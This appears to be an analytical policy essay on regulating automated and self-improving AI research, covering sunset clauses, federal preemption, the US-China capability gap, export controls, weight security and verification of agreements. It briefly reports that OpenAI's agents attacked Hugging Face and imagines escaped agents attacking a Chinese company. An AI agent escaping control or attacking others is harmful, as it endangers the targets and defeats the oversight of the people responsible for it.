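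Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, protect developers from rules that outlive their purpose. They can also raise the yearly cost of compliance. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, from the online school DeepLearning.AI, reports a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to begin complying for one high-risk system and $100,000 a year afterwards. Those systems are not frontier models, but compliance costs for frontier models are probably also highest at the start. On the German figures, compliance would average $160,000 a year over ten years, but $300,000 a year if the law expired after three years and the preparations had no further use. A sunset clause therefore suits a speed limit or a ban, where a mistaken rule does more harm, better than it suits a reporting system.

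### Should federal law displace state law?

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, could lower costs by replacing many sets of rules with one. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to critics, a patchwork of state laws makes it hard for companies to operate nationally. A developer would have to track different definitions, deadlines and forms, and a start-up approaching the thresholds would have to understand them all before it could afford a legal department.

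Federal preemption of the three state laws would so far bring developers only modest savings, because the laws share most of their wording. CSIS finds that nearly all the state and international frameworks it compared rest on the same four elements: a safety framework, public transparency, risk assessment and risk reduction. The main differences are in details such as deadlines. A developer can meet the strictest deadline everywhere, although it still has to check whether an incident meets each law's definition. Preemption would also leave the EU code's deadlines in place. The code gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

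Preemption would be more valuable if states began to limit research itself. Suppose California capped the share of research that AI may lead and New York imposed a 90-day wait on new models. A developer could hardly run a separate research programme for each state, so it would have to obey both rules everywhere or move the work. One state could decide how fast the whole country's AI advanced, without voters elsewhere having a say. This is a good reason for Congress to set any ban or limit on the pace of AI research nationally.

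Opponents of preemption have good reasons for keeping state reporting and audit laws. States have acted while Congress has not, and Illinois already requires outside audits. State attorneys general can also enforce the law when a federal administration will not. If Congress preempted these laws too early, as Khan fears, officials would know less about automated research than they do now.

A provision in New York's law could serve as a compromise. It lets the state's oversight office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, so that developers can follow the federal rule and send New York a copy of each report. This would remove most of the duplication and still let the state act if the federal rule ended. The provision covers only incident reports, and the office does not have to use it, but Congress could encourage the same arrangement for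 frameworks and audits.

Congress could also set a national minimum and let states exceed it, as Amodei proposes for most areas. This would give developers less certainty than a single national rule, because a state could add duties at any time. Accepting less certainty to keep the states involved seems reasonable for reporting, since extra reporting duties cost little. The case for a single federal rule is much stronger for limits on the pace of research, because each extra day of delay costs a large developer millions of dollars.

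## Would restraint at home hand the lead to other countries?

A rule that delays every American developer equally doesn't change their positions relative to each other, but it doesn't slow developers in China. Opponents of domestic limits argue that foreign rivals would keep their pace and catch up. The danger from self-improving AI would remain, because it doesn't depend on where the AI is built. A rule meant to reduce that danger could even increase it if the developers who took the lead were less careful or answered to a hostile government.

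The Trump administration holds a version of this view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads relations with China, said on 20 November that American laboratories must stay ahead because they are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also claimed that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

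A RAND study of American strategy identifies several uncertainties that affect the argument, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. They include whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can hold back a rival's programme. If AI spreads too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead, for example, falling a few months behind would do much less harm.

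### How large the lead is

Epoch AI compares countries using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The two comparisons measure different things, though they overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

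Even the four-month figure depends on the method. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. China's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored below a Google model that was five months old and above an OpenAI model that was eight months old, so it was between five and eight months behind.

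In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. But The Decoder reports that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI jointly tested its offensive cyber skills.

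| Comparison | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to about the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Combined score on many tests | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Combined score on many tests | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks (AISI) | AISI's own cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data to estimate that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones overall. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance, according to Caixin Global (2026). This is consistent with estimates of a gap of several months, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

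Nearly all of these figures describe models that outsiders can use, but a company would build a successor with its best internal model. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models, the American lead is larger than these figures show.

### How quickly restraint would use it up

Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are 120 days ahead of a Chinese rival that does not slow down. If a rule delays the Americans by 30 days per model generation, their lead disappears after four generations. If it delays them by 90 days per generation, they lose the lead during the second.

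In general, a lead of *L* days lasts

*L* ÷ (*d* − *s*)

generations, where *d* is the number of days the leader loses in each generation and *s* is the number the rival loses. If the rival loses at least as much time as the leader, the lead does not shrink at all.

| Days the leader loses per generation | Four-month lead, rival does not slow | Four-month lead, rival loses half as much | Seven-month lead, rival does not slow |
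|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 generations | 12 generations | 10.5 generations |
| 30 | 4 generations | 8 generations | 7 generations |
| 90 | 1.3 generations | 2.7 generations | 2.3 generations |

The first row matches the earlier example of a 60-day waiting period, which lengthened each generation from 120 days to 140. At that rate, a four-month lead would last more than two years. But a year-long ban would use up even a seven-month lead. The objection is strong against a long pause by one country, much weaker against a short wait, and weaker still against reporting rules, which cause almost no delay.

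The calculation also assumes that all the leading American companies slow down. When Anthropic alone postponed its next model by six weeks, other American companies could keep the country's lead.

### Compounding and copying

With self-improvement, the same delay could set a developer back further the later it comes. In the earlier example of full automation with an *r* of 1.5, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and the fifth only 1.8. A developer that pauses for 90 days at the start loses two-thirds of a doubling. If it pauses for 90 days at the fifth doubling, it loses at least 1.7 doublings and has less than a third of the efficiency it would otherwise have had. A rival that reached this stage while the leader waited could pull far ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, for example in cyberspace.

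A delay therefore reduces capability the least if it comes early. But Amodei's point about the 2023 pause applies here too, since researchers can learn more about controlling dangerous AI from more capable models.

Restraint at home can also slow foreign rivals that rely on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If a Chinese company gets some of its training data from American models, a delay in releasing those models also delays the Chinese company. The middle column of the table shows what happens if the rival loses half as much time as the leader, although nobody knows the true proportion.

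The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks. American companies restrict what their models will do on such tasks, so a rival relying on distillation would have less to copy. If so, Chinese developers might find it harder to take the lead than to stay a few months behind.

Amodei's waiting period would not take advantage of this dependence. A foreign developer could buy access to the new American model during the wait and use it for AI research, while the company that built it could not. Lawmakers could prevent this by barring customers from using the model for frontier AI research during the same period, though companies would struggle to tell that research from ordinary programming.

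### Spending the lead on safety

A country with a lead can spend some of it on safety, as the Institute for Progress proposes in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). With a four-month lead, American developers could spend two months improving their monitoring and still be two months ahead. They could not do this repeatedly unless they rebuilt the lead.

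The alternative is to keep the whole lead and reach more powerful AI sooner, with less safety work done. That makes sense if the main danger is a hostile government with powerful AI, but much less sense if it is losing control of AI, because an uncontrollable system would be dangerous whichever country built it.

Rival governments have the same reason to be careful. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to a report by China's official news agency cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is weak evidence of restraint, because Chinese rules still exempt laboratories' internal research.

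### Chips and model weights

Export controls could preserve the American lead by slowing Chinese developers. If a chip shortage delayed them by 20 days per generation, a rule that delayed American developers by 30 days would shrink the lead by only 10 days each generation, and a four-month lead would last 12 generations instead of four.

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they had been able to rent computing power. The interim rule increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries, Mint reports.

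Controls may lose their effect over time. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips. He thinks they are probably many years behind, but a successful Chinese chip industry would remove much of America's leverage. The Institute for Progress plan's tighter controls on chipmaking equipment could delay that.

None of this would help much if a rival stole the leading model's weights, because the rival would then have the model without months of research or a costly training run. It would still need chips to run large numbers of agents, so export controls would limit the damage. Fist and colleagues recommend that defence officials, intelligence agencies and CAISI agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility.

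Slowing down to improve security can therefore protect a lead, but only if the reduced risk of theft outweighs the lost time. Suppose a six-week delay shortens a 120-day lead by 42 days and theft would eliminate it. For one model alone, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft by more than 35 percentage points. Few security projects could be counted on to achieve that, but the improvements would also protect later models, and a delay at one company might not reduce the national lead.

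### The US–China dialogue

U.S. restraint would not hand China the lead if an agreement slowed both countries equally. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

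On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, while rejecting any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

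The two governments have made some progress on warnings and military use, but they have not announced any limit on automated research. The incident channel could still help if, for instance, escaped American agents attacked a Chinese company, because a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. Fist and colleagues want the two countries to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for a rapid rise in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

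### How countries could check on each other

Neither government would slow its developers for long if it suspected the other of cheating. Chan and colleagues therefore want countries to develop verification tools for possible future agreements, and they cite two reports from 2025. *Verifying international agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six layers of verification. Some rely on security features inside AI chips, some on separate devices that monitor the chips, and some on people, including whistleblowers. Much of this technology still needs development and testing. *Verification for international AI governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is about how countries could check compliance without exposing sensitive information.

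To check compliance with an agreement, two countries could each start by declaring their large data centres. A monitoring device would record a digital fingerprint of every job the chips ran. Inspectors from both countries would then rerun a random sample of jobs in a secure room and compare the results with the records. If 1% of the jobs broke the agreement, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

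The inspectors would also have to recognise a violation. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months and is hard to disguise. Automated research consists largely of running a finished model and doing small experiments, which can look much like serving customers. Countries could therefore verify a limit on large training runs more easily than a limit on self-improvement.

Undeclared sites are another problem. Intelligence agencies could find the largest hidden data centres by tracking electricity use and chip shipments, but they might miss one with 10,000 chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would use about 15 megawatts, no more than some factories. A site that size couldn't match the leading developers' computing power, but better algorithms would make it more useful every year.

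### Would companies move their research abroad?

Developers could try to escape a domestic rule by leaving the country, but the largest ones would find this difficult. They cannot move their data centres, and building new ones abroad would take years and a great deal of electricity. They would also need American chips, which are subject to export controls. Caixin Global reports that Stanford's AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, and few other countries could come close to that. Many of the developers' customers and researchers are also in the United States.

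Congress could give companies less reason to move abroad by applying its rules to any company that sells frontier models in the United States, much as the EU does in its own market. A company could still avoid the rules by developing its best model abroad and keeping it for internal use, so a law would also have to cover research by foreign affiliates that an American company controls.

Automating research could make relocation easier. A company that depends on a thousand researchers has to persuade them to move, but one whose AI agents do most of the research could leave its staff in California and rent computing power elsewhere. A 60-day wait would hardly justify the expense, but a ban lasting years might, especially for the founders of a new laboratory, who would have no American data centres to leave behind.
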